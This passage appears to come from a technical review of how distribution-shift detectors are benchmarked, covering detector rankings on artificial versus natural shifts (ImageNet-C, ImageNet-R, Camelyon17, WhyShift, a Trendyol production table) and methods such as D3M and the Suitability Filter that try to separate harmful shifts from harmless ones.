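The detectors' ranking on artificial corruptions predicted their ranking on each natural dataset almost as well as the natural datasets' rankings predicted each other. With 14 detectors, a correlation above about 0.54 is significant at the 5% level, but this assumes the detectors are separate methods. Three of them have identical scores on both natural datasets, so they count as one there. Several others compute their scores from the same classifier outputs, which also makes the rankings more likely to agree.

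The detectors' AUROC scores ranged from 64 to 87 on ImageNet-R but only from 54 to 59 on ImageNetV2, where they barely worked. A detector can therefore have the same rank on both datasets but be much less useful on ImageNetV2.

DisCoPatch shows the most striking change of rank. The researchers included this detector as a supervised comparison because it learns from examples of shifted images. It scored 90.6 on ImageNetV2, more than 30 points above the best of the 14. On ImageNet-R it scored 72.0, and 12 of the 14 beat it. On ImageNet-C, the artificial dataset, it came second. Its rank therefore differs far more between the two natural datasets than between ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C.

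Gabetni and colleagues also tested 12 anomaly detectors, which model what normal images look like. The detectors' ranking on ImageNet-C correlates at 0.47 with their ranking on ImageNet-R and at −0.15 with their ranking on ImageNetV2. The second figure is unreliable because all 12 had AUROC scores between 50 and 55 on ImageNetV2, and most of those with higher scores did worse on the paper's other measures. One possible explanation is that some detectors did slightly worse than guessing and their scores were reversed before publication.

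All of these scores are for single images. A test on a batch could rank the same methods differently because it adds up weak signals.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested their detectors on a natural shift from MNIST digits to USPS, a set of digits scanned from US mail. They graph the results but do not rank the detectors for this shift. The experiment also used smaller images than their tests of artificial shifts on MNIST, and 1,000 validation images instead of 10,000. Any change in the detectors' ranking could therefore come from these differences as well as from the natural shift.

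### Does sample size change the order?

Detectors improve at different rates as samples grow, so two benchmarks can rank them differently just because one uses larger samples. The data from Rabanser and colleagues show this with the artificial shifts held fixed. Among the eight detectors that use KS, chi-squared or binomial tests, the rankings at n = 10 and n = 10,000 have a correlation of only 0.59. KS tests on raw pixels rose from a tie for sixth place to third. The domain classifier did badly with up to 100 target images but nearly caught up with the others on larger samples.

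Within the small range of sample sizes that Ginsberg and colleagues tested, sample size affected the ranking of detectors less than the dataset did. The correlation between the rankings at n = 10 and n = 50 was 0.78 on CIFAR-10.1, 0.74 on Camelyon17 and 0.56 on the heart data. All three are higher than every correlation between datasets at n = 50. Many of the detection rates at n = 10 are close to 5%, which adds noise and probably lowers these three correlations.

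A detector can perform much better with much larger samples. In the table for n = 50, deep-kernel MMD flagged CIFAR-10.1 no more often than it raised false alarms. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020), which introduced the method, trained the kernel on 1,000 images from each dataset and tested it on another 1,031. There, deep-kernel MMD outperformed the other tests, and the results gave strong evidence of a shift.

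All ten repetitions of that experiment used the same 2,031 photographs, the whole of the chosen version of CIFAR-10.1. They therefore show how much the result depends on the split and the training, but not how much it would vary with new photographs. The comparison also left out ensembles, so it can't show whether deep-kernel MMD would overtake them with enough data.

The method's detection rate on CIFAR-10.1 fell from 0.24 at n = 10 to 0.10 at n = 20 and 0.05 at n = 50, even though more images should make a real shift easier to detect. The rate at n = 10 may reflect instability in training a kernel on so few images, so a ranking that relies on it deserves little trust.

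### Does the representation change the order?

A detector's rank also depends on the image features it receives. Gabetni and colleagues compared five methods that learn from clean images and an unlabelled mixture of clean and shifted ones. With features from a vision transformer, Dist-PU beat LaGAM, with average scores of 90.6 and 89.8 over four shifted datasets. With features from a ResNet-50, LaGAM led 77.5 to 70.0.

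Other changes of representation leave the order almost unchanged. When the researchers used features from block 11 of the transformer instead of block 6, all five scores fell, but only the third and fourth methods swapped places, and they were just 0.03 points apart.

The share of shifted images in the mixture had a larger effect. When it dropped from 50% to 5%, Dist-PU fell from second to fourth, and a method called DC-PU rose from last to third. The network and the datasets were the same, so changing this share alone can change how these methods rank. But these methods also train on the mixture, so part of the effect may come from having fewer shifted examples to learn from.

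Studies that compare tests often try to control for the representation. For example, *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) used the same feature-extraction architecture for its domain classifiers and deep-kernel tests on CIFAR-10.1. This keeps one method from scoring higher just because its network is better designed. The networks can still learn different features because each method trains its network with a different objective.

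In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and used two others as targets, keeping only the classes shared by source and target. They then ran eight tests from two software libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on the classifiers' features in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images.

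With ResNet-18 features and the UCMerced collection as the target, the Cramér–von Mises test had high detection rates even with 16 images. This test resembles the KS test but adds up the differences between two cumulative distributions over their whole range instead of taking only the largest. NannyML's detector for Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, rarely raised an alarm with 16 images but improved as the windows grew.

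Almansour and Tonguz found that the same test could behave differently with another classifier or target, and they advise choosing detectors under the conditions expected in use. But they define the detection rate on shifted windows only, and their main comparison gives no false-alarm rates. A test that raises alarms too often would also score well at 16 images, so the ranking of the eight tests is uncertain even for this one target.

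### Does any study isolate the kind of shift?

None of these studies runs the same detectors on artificial and natural shifts with the same representation, sample size and shift size, so none can show that different detectors do better on natural shifts because those shifts are natural.

| Study | Kinds of shift | Same representation for every shift? | Same sample size? | Shifts of equal size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
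| Ginsberg and colleagues | Natural | No | Yes | No |
| Bar-Shalom and colleagues | Both | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gabetni and colleagues | Both | Yes | Single images | No |
| Almansour and Tonguz | Natural | Retrained for each target | Yes | No |
| *ASK-NN* | Artificial | Yes | Yes | Tested over a range |

Bar-Shalom and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They ran every detector on the same source images, with the same network and window size, so neither sample size nor representation can explain why the tests on features did well on ImageNet-O and badly on the zoom. But the two shifts differ in more than whether they are natural or artificial. ImageNet-O contains new kinds of object, while the zoom shows familiar objects slightly smaller and lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.8 points. An artificial shift that introduced new kinds of object might favour the tests on features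 just as much.

The kind of shift can change which detector works best when everything else is fixed, at least in artificial data. In *ASK-NN*, the best test for a change in the mean was not the best for a change in variance, although every test used the raw values of 250 samples from each distribution. The paper tested each shift at 20 strengths, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice of size. An older nearest-neighbour test lost almost all its power when only the variance changed.

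Both of those shifts are artificial, yet the tests rank differently on them. Rankings may also differ between natural shifts for the same reason, since a new hospital and a re-created photo collection change different properties of the images. If so, knowing which properties changed would help more in choosing a detector than knowing whether the shift was natural.

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R could provide a more direct test. A researcher could use a domain classifier's accuracy to match the sizes of the two shifts, then run the same batch detectors on both. The test would need several corruptions, because results could differ as much between two corruptions as between one corruption and ImageNet-R.

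## Do the benchmarks separate harmful shifts from harmless ones?

Most of the benchmarks count every shift as something to detect, even if the classifier is just as accurate on the new data. This is correct for a two-sample test, because its null hypothesis, p(x) = q(x), is false whenever the input distributions differ at all. But a clinic wants an alarm only when its classifier starts making more mistakes, because staff have to investigate each alarm.

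The size of a shift puts an upper limit on the harm but no lower one. Let a(x) be the chance that the classifier is right on input x. If the relation between input and label stays the same, the fall in accuracy is

∫ a(x)[p(x) − q(x)] dx

When only the input distribution changes, accuracy can fall by at most the total variation distance T between the old and new input distributions, so a shift with T = 0.10 lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The shift may also leave accuracy unchanged, or raise it if easy inputs become more common. If p(y | x) changes as well, the limit no longer holds.

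Class knock-out can do much less harm than the limit allows. If a classifier has 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes, removing one class completely gives T = 0.10 but lowers accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Accuracy falls that much only if the classifier made no mistakes on the missing class. If it was right on only 60% of that class, overall accuracy rises to 93.3%. The usual benchmarks still count missing this shift as a failure by the detector.

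### Two detectable shifts that did no damage

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in two standard image collections. In MNIST, the sixes slant differently in the official training and test sets. The p-value for the sixes was far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the difference did not hurt the classifier's performance.

COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. The source had viewing angles from 0° to 175°, and the target had angles from 180° to 355°. The tests detected a clear shift between the two halves, but none when the researchers mixed all the angles at random. The classifier's accuracy did not drop on the new angles.

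The researchers judged harm using a small number of labels. A domain classifier ranks the target images by how confidently it assigns them to the target data. A person labels the top-ranked images, and the researcher checks the deployed classifier's predictions against those labels. If its accuracy on these images is well below its accuracy on source data, the shift counts as harmful. By this method, the MNIST split was harmless, while a medium amount of rotation, translation and zoom on MNIST was harmful.

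Rabanser and colleagues report that this requires labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. For 10,000 images, that means 10 to 100 labels, which is enough to notice a collapse in accuracy but not a small decline. If the classifier gets 9 of 10 right, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 55% to almost 100%. If it gets 95 of 100 right, the interval runs from 89% to 98%.

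The method can also exaggerate the harm, because it measures accuracy on the most unusual images. Suppose noise affects a tenth of the target images, and the classifier is right on 50% of the noisy images and 95% of the others. Its accuracy on the whole target is 90.5%, but its measured accuracy would be about 50% if the top-ranked images were all noisy.

### D3M: raising an alarm when predictions become unstable

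Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a detector called D3M to react only to shifts that lower accuracy. Like Detectron, it measures how much alternative classifiers disagree with the deployed one. Unlike Detectron, it needs no training and no source data after deployment. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier with a last layer that gives a normal distribution for each class score instead of a single number. The deployed prediction ȳ is the class with the highest average probability.
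2. Draw m held-out source inputs. For each one, draw a set of scores from its distribution, convert them to probabilities, and pick a class ŷ at random with those probabilities. Do this 5,000 times, and keep the highest share of picks that differ from the deployed predictions:

   φ = max over k of (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

3. Repeat step 2 on 1,000 random source samples to learn which values of φ are normal.
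4. After deployment, compute φ on m target inputs. Raise an alarm if it reaches the highest α share of the source values.

Each of the 5,000 draws represents an alternative classifier, but the implementation draws the scores for each input separately, so φ mostly reflects the deployed classifier's average uncertainty. With 50 inputs, φ would typically be about 28% if each pick had a 10% chance of differing, and about 42% if the chance were 20%. A harmless shift that makes the classifier less confident could therefore trigger an alarm, and D3M could miss a harmful shift if the classifier is confidently wrong.

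The supporting theory also fails to show that more disagreement implies lower accuracy. The proof requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε) between source and target, where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance and ε is the classifier's error on the source. But disagreement can't rise by more than the total variation distance, so the condition fails for every real shift. The converse does hold under the paper's assumptions. If accuracy falls and the labelling rule stays the same, at least one good alternative disagrees more on the target. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect more disagreement under harmful shifts, but it doesn't rule out more disagreement under harmless ones.

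### The hospital study

Nguyen and colleagues tested both harmful and harmless shifts on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. Their model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. In the first experiment, they trained it on records up to mid-2017 and monitored each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, so a good detector should have raised few alarms. D3M's alarm rate was low compared with those of the other detectors.

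In the second experiment, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and then between 0% and 100% of the test patients were replaced with people over 85. Performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew. All the detectors flagged these shifts, and D3M did about as well as the best of them.

This design is better than a benchmark in which every shift is harmful, but its measure of harm is weak. The paper defines deterioration by the error rate, and only 3% to 4.5% of patients died in each half-year, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would always have been at least 95% accurate. In the age experiment, that model's accuracy would fall from 99.2% to 92.2%, because 0.8% of the youngest group died and 7.8% of the oldest. Differences in death rates alone could therefore produce much of the contrast between the two experiments.

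The researchers also chose D3M's settings partly to get a high detection rate on the shifted data. A hospital can't tune the settings this way for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

### A benchmark table with two false-alarm levels

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17 and the UCI heart disease data. All three shifts lower accuracy, so good scores on them don't show that a detector ignores harmless shifts. The same is true of Ginsberg and colleagues' results for Detectron, although they too designed it to find harmful shifts.

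The new table also mixes two false-alarm levels. Its detection rates for the seven older detectors match those from Ginsberg and colleagues in all 21 cases with 50 examples. Ginsberg and colleagues tested at the 5% level, while Nguyen and colleagues state a level of 10% for all their experiments (though the captions of their hospital graphs give 5%). A detector that is allowed twice as many false alarms will also detect more shifts.

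D3M beat Detectron in three of nine comparisons. The last column below gives an estimate of how Detectron would have done at the 10% level, assuming its statistic follows a normal distribution with the same spread before and after the shift.

| Dataset and sample size | D3M, 10% level | Detectron, 5% level | Detectron, estimate for 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI heart disease, n = 10 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
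| CIFAR-10.1, n = 10 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17, n = 50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

By these estimates, D3M's lead shrinks to one point on two datasets, and D3M falls behind on the third. The correction may be too large, because Nguyen and colleagues kept only runs in which D3M's measured false-alarm rate on source data was below 10%.

### Testing for lost accuracy directly

Another approach is to change the null hypothesis. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, start from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m:

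H0: μ_target < μ_source − m  
H1: μ_target ≥ μ_source − m

Here μ is the average estimated chance that a prediction is correct. To estimate that chance, the method computes 12 numbers from the classifier's outputs on each input, such as the largest class score and the entropy of the prediction. A logistic regression trained on labelled source data converts them into a probability. A one-sided t-test then compares the two averages. If it rejects H0, the classifier is "suitable" for the target, and otherwise the result is "inconclusive". When a sample is too small, this test is usually inconclusive, whereas an ordinary detector usually flags no shift.

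Pouget and colleagues set the margin m to 0 in their main experiments. A target with the same estimated accuracy as the source would then pass only 5% of the time, however large the sample, so a clinic would need a positive margin. With a margin of 3 points and estimated probabilities that have a standard deviation of 0.3, the clinic would need about 1,200 images each from the source and the target for an unchanged target to pass 80% of the time.

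The researchers tested the method on three WILDS datasets, including the satellite images in FMoW, which they divided by region and year. Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS in which shifts cause large losses in accuracy, but some of the shifts in these subsets are harmless. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Region | Source years | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
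| Europe | 59.4% | 68.1% | 60.8% | 58.4% | 46.6% |
| Asia | 60.9% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 59.5% |
| Americas | 63.4% | 60.9% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.9% |

In Europe, the classifier did better on images from 2014 than on those from the source years, about the same in 2015 and 2016, and much worse in 2017. A detector that raised an alarm for all four years would be correct that the inputs had shifted, but the classifier's performance dropped sharply only in 2017.

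On FMoW, the filter never marked a target as suitable in the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the target than on the source. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the target, it marked the target as suitable over 80% of the time. But the full set of nearly 29,000 experiments reuses only 46 target sets, many of which overlap, so the perfect record on targets with a large accuracy drop is less certain than it looks. On the later years, 91.9% of the filter's decisions were correct, but about three quarters of those targets were unsuitable, so returning "inconclusive" every time would have been correct about 75% of the time.

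A signal that tracks accuracy on source data can stop doing so after a shift. When Pouget and colleagues used only the standard deviation of the class scores, the filter wrongly cleared 17% of unsuitable sets from the source years and 81% of those from later years. On the later years, the largest class score alone did as well as all 12 signals together. Even the full filter often overestimated accuracy on the target, and they suggest correcting the margin with a small labelled sample. They did not run any rival detectors, so their results can't be used to rank the filter against BBSD or D3M.

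### Harm that the inputs don't reveal

Detectors can also miss harm altogether, because accuracy can fall without any change in the inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of the lost accuracy comes from changes in p(y | x). They compared source and target on inputs that both contain, weighting each input x in proportion to

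p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

If a classifier is less accurate in the target on this shared set of inputs, the relation between input and label must have changed. The researchers applied the method to five tabular datasets on income, house moves, public health insurance, taxi trips and road accidents. Their benchmark, WhyShift, highlights seven shifts:

| Prediction task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to p(y \| x) |
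|---|---|---|
| Taxi trip length, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

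The only artificial shift in the table, made by changing the mix of age groups within one state, is also the only shift with no loss from a change in p(y | x). Benchmarks that add noise, blur images or resample rows by their features are also meant to leave p(y | x) unchanged, so they don't contain the change that caused most of the loss in five of the six natural shifts.

Liu and colleagues also looked at 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of them, more than half of the loss came from changes in p(y | x), although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. Since these pairs all had large losses, the percentage doesn't describe natural shifts in general. It also may not apply to images, where Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be rarer because a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it.

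An ordinary detector would probably still raise an alarm in many of these cases, because the inputs usually change too. People in Puerto Rico and California have different jobs, for example. But the size of the difference in jobs would be a poor measure of how much accuracy had fallen.

Recording more about each person can reveal a hidden shift. The income data did not include how well people speak English. When the researchers added this column, the loss from moving a model from California to Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. A test on the new column could also detect that the two populations differ in how well they speak English. The column made no significant difference for South Dakota, so its value depends on where the model will be used.

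### How the ranking changes when harmless shifts count as negatives

A benchmark could treat an alarm on a harmless shift as an error, just like an alarm on unshifted data. For example, it could score detectors by their detection rate on harmful shifts minus their alarm rate on harmless ones. A detector that found every difference between p and q would then score zero, although it would get a perfect score on most current benchmarks.

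The results from Rabanser and colleagues give a rough idea of the effect. Class knock-out can lower average accuracy only slightly, and noise too weak to see probably has little effect on it either. In the table, which covers tests with 1,000 target images, these two shifts count as harmless and the other eight artificial shifts as harmful.

| | BBSD with KS | Untrained autoencoder with MMD |
|---|---|---|
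| Usual score: detection rate on all ten shifts | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Detection rate on eight harmful shifts | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Alarm rate on two harmless shifts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| New score: difference between the two rates | 0.56 | 0.54 |

BBSD's lead shrinks from 9 points to about 3, partly because it is good at detecting a missing class. The remaining difference is too small to rank the two detectors. Some of the eight other shifts may also be harmless.

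In other cases the ranking of the tests would reverse. When Badea and colleagues altered only the internal representations of their X-ray classifiers, the outputs stayed the same, so accuracy could not have fallen. The test on internal representations always raised an alarm and the test on outputs never did, so the first would score higher on a benchmark that rewards every detection and lower on one that penalizes needless alarms.

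Tests on outputs wouldn't always benefit, though. In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, these tests missed nearly all changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. Those misses were harmless if the classifier works equally well for both sexes, but not if it works worse for women.

A shift can also harm one model but not another that receives the same images. Sagawa and colleagues trained two classifiers, and the shift to the new hospital in Camelyon17 seriously harmed only one of them. A benchmark that allowed a loss of up to 2 points would therefore have to label this shift harmful for the ordinary model and harmless for the one that had first learned from the new hospital's unlabelled patches.

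## How can artificial shifts be made to predict performance on real ones?

Researchers can control the strength of a shift and still use real data by mixing data from two real sources in chosen proportions, or by inserting a known change into data from a live system. These methods avoid some of the problems with adding noise or blur, though a detector may still score differently on data from a new hospital.

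### Mixing hospitals and cameras

If a fraction w of the target comes from a new hospital and the rest comes from the source, the sample required to detect the shift grows roughly as 1/w², similar to the scaling when a fraction δ of the images is edited. Unlike the edited images, the new hospital's images are real and include all its differences in staining, scanners and patients.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, trained a tumour classifier on images from one hospital in Camelyon17, then built a target dataset with 90% of its images from that hospital and 10% from another. They also built an artificial counterpart from CIFAR-10, with 90% clean photographs and 10% with the most severe contrast corruption. In further experiments on both datasets, they varied the share of shifted images.

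Changing w changes only the amount of unfamiliar data, so plotting detection rate against w would show how much unfamiliar data a detector needs to detect the shift. The design can't separate the effects of the new hospital's staining, scanner and patients, because adding the hospital's data introduces all three at once.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, kept the natural shift between cameras in iWildCam and added an artificial one. They drew new species proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1, and resampled the photographs to match. If species k has an original share P_k, its new share has an average of P_k and a standard deviation of

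√[P_k(1 − P_k)/(γ + 1)]

They set γ to 10, so a species that makes up 10% of the photographs typically gains or loses about 9 percentage points, and most rare species almost disappear. This is a large shift, and a detector benchmark would also need milder ones. With γ = 1,000, the same species' share would typically change by about 1 point.

Comparing the natural shift with the combined one isolates the effect of the species mix, because the cameras stay the same. Correia and Louizos made the same comparison on ImageNet-C. The table shows how often each method's prediction set, a set of possible labels for an image, included the correct label. The target was 90%.

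| Method | iWildCam | iWildCam, reweighted | ImageNet-C, severity 3 | ImageNet-C, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| Larger sets when predictions are uncertain | 95.2% | 88.6% | 93.7% | 59.7% |
| Separate threshold for each image | 67.7% | 38.0% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Reweighted source data (best version) | 88.2% | 88.2% | 93.5% | 93.1% |

Separate thresholds helped on ImageNet-C but did worse than no correction on iWildCam. Enlarging the sets worked on three of the four targets and did almost nothing on the fourth. A benchmark with only one of these targets would have given a misleading ranking.

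Neither paper tested shift detectors. A prediction set fails when it omits the right label, so its scores don't predict how often a detector will miss a difference between inputs. Zhou and colleagues also used labelled target data, which a shift detector doesn't have. But the papers' designs suit detectors. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the shares of real scanners and sites in a similar way, and D3M's developers mixed age groups.

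### Injecting a change into production data

The 137.5-million-row shopping table in which Pullu and colleagues altered some of the data feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Each row describes a collection of products. The table had no usable outcomes, and columns such as the cart count contained only zeros, so the researchers made up a yes-or-no label from two rules:

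- Rule A gives "yes" if the collection has any visual similarity to the item it was built around, which is true of 22% of rows.
- Rule B gives "yes" if it has any textual similarity, which is true of 45%.

The rules disagree on 57% of rows. The labels follow rule A for the first 60% of the table and then move towards rule B suddenly, in one of two gradual patterns, or in repeated on-off cycles. The researchers set the share of rows that could change and the probability that each of those rows would switch to rule B.

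| Setting | Rows that could change | Probability of switching | Labels changed at full strength | Share of "yes" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 0.75 | 25.8% | 22% to 32% |
| Weak | 10% | 0.25 | 1.4% | 22.0% to 22.5% |

The features never changed, so a detector that tests only features could not find this drift. All the tests included the made-up label as an extra column. In a real deployment, that column would have to contain recorded outcomes rather than the model's predictions, which depend only on the features.

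The researchers divided the data table into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference sample. Exact MMD is too slow for so many rows, so one of their detectors approximates it by converting each row into 200 random features and measuring the distance between the average features of the bucket and the reference sample. The results table compares this detector with two others, averaging over the four patterns of drift.

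| Detector | Detection rate, strong | False-alarm rate, strong | Detection rate, weak | False-alarm rate, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-feature MMD | 80.4% | 3.2% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | 10.2% | 13.7% | 9.7% |
| KS test on each column | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 80.4% figure is an average over buckets with different amounts of drift. Random-feature MMD flagged 20 of 21 drifted buckets when the change was sudden, but only 15 of 21 when it was gradual, probably because the early buckets had barely changed. Each scenario ran only once.

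The strong setting changes 18 times as many labels as the weak one, so the results don't show at what strength between the two detection begins. Pullu and colleagues suggest testing a series of intermediate strengths, with repeated runs.

The weak drift may have been large enough to detect. With 100,000 reference rows and a full bucket, a test on the share of "yes" labels alone would detect a rise from 22.0% to 22.5% about 99% of the time, if the rows were independent and the reference sample was representative. But two unaltered buckets the researchers examined differed from the reference by up to 2% on each measure. For the label, a 2% difference is about 0.4 percentage points, almost as much as the weak drift. A more sensitive test might therefore also have flagged many unaltered buckets.

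### Why the unaltered rows were not a clean control

Bucket 25, one of the unaltered buckets, did differ from the reference. Its collections were 19% larger on average, their similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower, and 19.1% of its labels were "yes", compared with 21.9% in the reference. Random-feature MMD was right to flag this bucket, but the benchmark counted the flag as a false alarm.

This bucket seems to account for the entire 3.2%. In three of the four strong scenarios, the detector flagged one of 29 unaltered buckets, and in the fourth it flagged one of 38. The researchers had also set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the values from 29 of those buckets. With so few values, the usual way of calculating that percentile gives a number below the largest value, so one false alarm was almost guaranteed.

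The researchers sorted the rows by a scrambled version of the collection's identifier, which keeps each collection's rows together. A few collections with many rows could therefore make one bucket unusual. They suggest that many similar collections entered the table at once, or that the bucket matches a product category. They also suggest daily traffic patterns, but those are hard to reconcile with this ordering.

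For the KS test, the researchers compared the first 10,000 rows of a separate reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket. Two columns of identification numbers had a KS gap of about 0.20 in every bucket, while the drift changed the label column by only about 0.06. With 11 columns and these sample sizes, a gap of about 0.02 is enough to raise an alarm, so the identifiers alone were enough to raise one in every bucket. The researchers kept the identifiers because production tables usually contain them, and they didn't test whether removing them or sampling rows at random would have fixed this.

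### Do rankings carry over in accuracy estimation?

There is more evidence on a related task, accuracy estimation, which predicts a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data, often from the same outputs that shift detectors use. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods, including two versions of its own method. For CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), the tests used both artificial corruptions and natural sets, such as re-created test sets and sketches. The next table compares the methods' rankings by average error.

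| Rankings compared | Spearman |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: artificial and natural | 0.80 |
| ImageNet: artificial and natural | 0.70 |
| Tiny-ImageNet: artificial and natural | 0.72 |
| Artificial: CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 0.32 |
| Natural: CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | −0.15 |

The ranking of methods on artificial shifts predicted their ranking on natural shifts fairly well when the source dataset was the same. The ranking on natural shifts of CIFAR-10 did not predict the ranking on natural shifts of ImageNet at all. So a hospital choosing a method may learn more from artificial shifts of its own data than from natural shifts of someone else's. These correlations are rough because they come from only 11 methods, several of them closely related.

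They also don't show changes among the top-ranked methods. On ImageNet, the method that was most accurate on corruptions came third on the natural sets, while one version of the researchers' method rose from fourth to first. Another method fell from seventh to last, and its average error rose from 5.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

Similarly, in *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025), five older methods ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10-C and on two re-created versions of CIFAR-10. The paper's new method was less consistent. One of its two variants came first on each re-created set, but neither was in the top two on the corruptions. Average thresholded confidence, which counts how many predictions exceed a confidence threshold set on source data, came first on the corruptions but last of all seven methods on three subpopulation shifts, including two in Amazon reviews.

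The choice of classifier can also affect how methods rank. On a re-created CIFAR-10 test set, Li and colleagues ranked both versions of average thresholded confidence below every other method, while Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues found that method the best of the five older ones. Li and colleagues included classifiers from different stages of training, which may explain the conflict. A benchmark should therefore use the classifier that the hospital will deploy.

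Research on training robust classifiers also suggests some carry-over from artificial to real shifts. Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods and found that methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others. Simple image augmentations did best overall on both computer-generated and real images. But in two of the five real-image collections, the researchers had created the shifts by selecting images.

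### A benchmark for one Camelyon17 detector

A hospital network that wants to test BBSD on its two-class tumour classifier needs only one KS test, on the tumour probability.

The network could split the ten slides from each of three source hospitals into six for training the classifier, two for the reference and two for the no-shift control. Doing this five times, with different control slides each time, would use every source slide as a control once. The control slides would be as new to the classifier as the target slides, unlike in the official split.

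The alarm threshold for each round should come from the control slides of the other four rounds. This avoids the problem in the Trendyol study, which used the same buckets to set the threshold and to measure false alarms, but it assumes that the detector behaves similarly in every round. Even if none of the 30 control slides raised an alarm when tested one at a time, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would reach 12%.

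Each test sample could contain 100 patches from each of one, two or three slides. If patches from the same slide have a correlation of 0.1, 300 patches from three slides provide about as much information as 28 independent patches, while 300 from one slide provide only about as much as 10. Plotting detection rate against the number of slides would therefore be more useful than plotting it against the number of patches.

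Mixing whole slides also gives a more realistic result than mixing patches. If 10% of incoming slides are from a new hospital, 73% of three-slide samples contain none from that hospital, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can't flag more than about 31% of the samples. A sample of 300 patches drawn at random from the same mix would almost always include some from the new hospital, which would make the task look much easier.

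The network can measure the detection rates R₀ to R₃ for samples with zero, one, two and three new-hospital slides. The expected rate for any proportion w is then

R(w) = (1 − w)³R₀ + 3w(1 − w)²R₁ + 3w²(1 − w)R₂ + w³R₃

**The shifts.** The benchmark needs several kinds of shift, because rankings that hold for one kind often fail for another.

| Shift | Settings | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
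| New hospital | 1, 2 or 3 of 3 slides | Natural shift with adjustable strength |
| More tumour patches, same hospitals | 60%, 75% or 90% instead of 50% | Changes prevalence but not the images within each class |
| New hospital and more tumour patches | Every combination | The effects might cancel out |
| Same colour change on every slide | Several strengths | Imitates a new scanner |
| Different colour change on each slide | Same strengths | Tests whether consistency makes detection easier |
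| Unedited patches, processed and saved like the edited ones | One setting | Measures alarms caused by file processing |

The combined shift matters because BBSD tests only the classifier's outputs. If the classifier misses many tumours at the new hospital, the share of positive predictions falls. A rise in the true share of tumours could offset that fall, and BBSD might raise no alarm even though the classifier is failing.

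The network could match the size of each artificial shift to that of the new hospital's shift, using a domain classifier's accuracy on general image features as the measure of size. It should not use the KS gap in tumour probability, because BBSD tests that gap directly and matching on it would almost guarantee similar detection rates. If the domain classifier is nearly perfect for both shifts, the network should also compare them in samples where the proportion of altered slides in one equals the proportion of new-hospital slides in the other.

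The benchmark should label each shift as harmful or harmless. Camelyon17 includes labels for every patch, so benchmark designers can measure the loss of accuracy directly and call a shift harmful if the loss exceeds, say, 2 percentage points. Koh and colleagues measured a 23-point drop at the fifth hospital. At that rate, a stream with 10% of its patches from that hospital would lose 2.3 points overall, and one with 5% would lose about 1.1. Patients at the new hospital would face the full 23-point drop in both cases, so the benchmark should record their loss separately.

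The network could also run the benchmark on a second classifier that had first learned from the new hospital's unlabelled patches, like the one Sagawa and colleagues trained. The same images would then be a harmful shift for one classifier and a harmless shift for the other.

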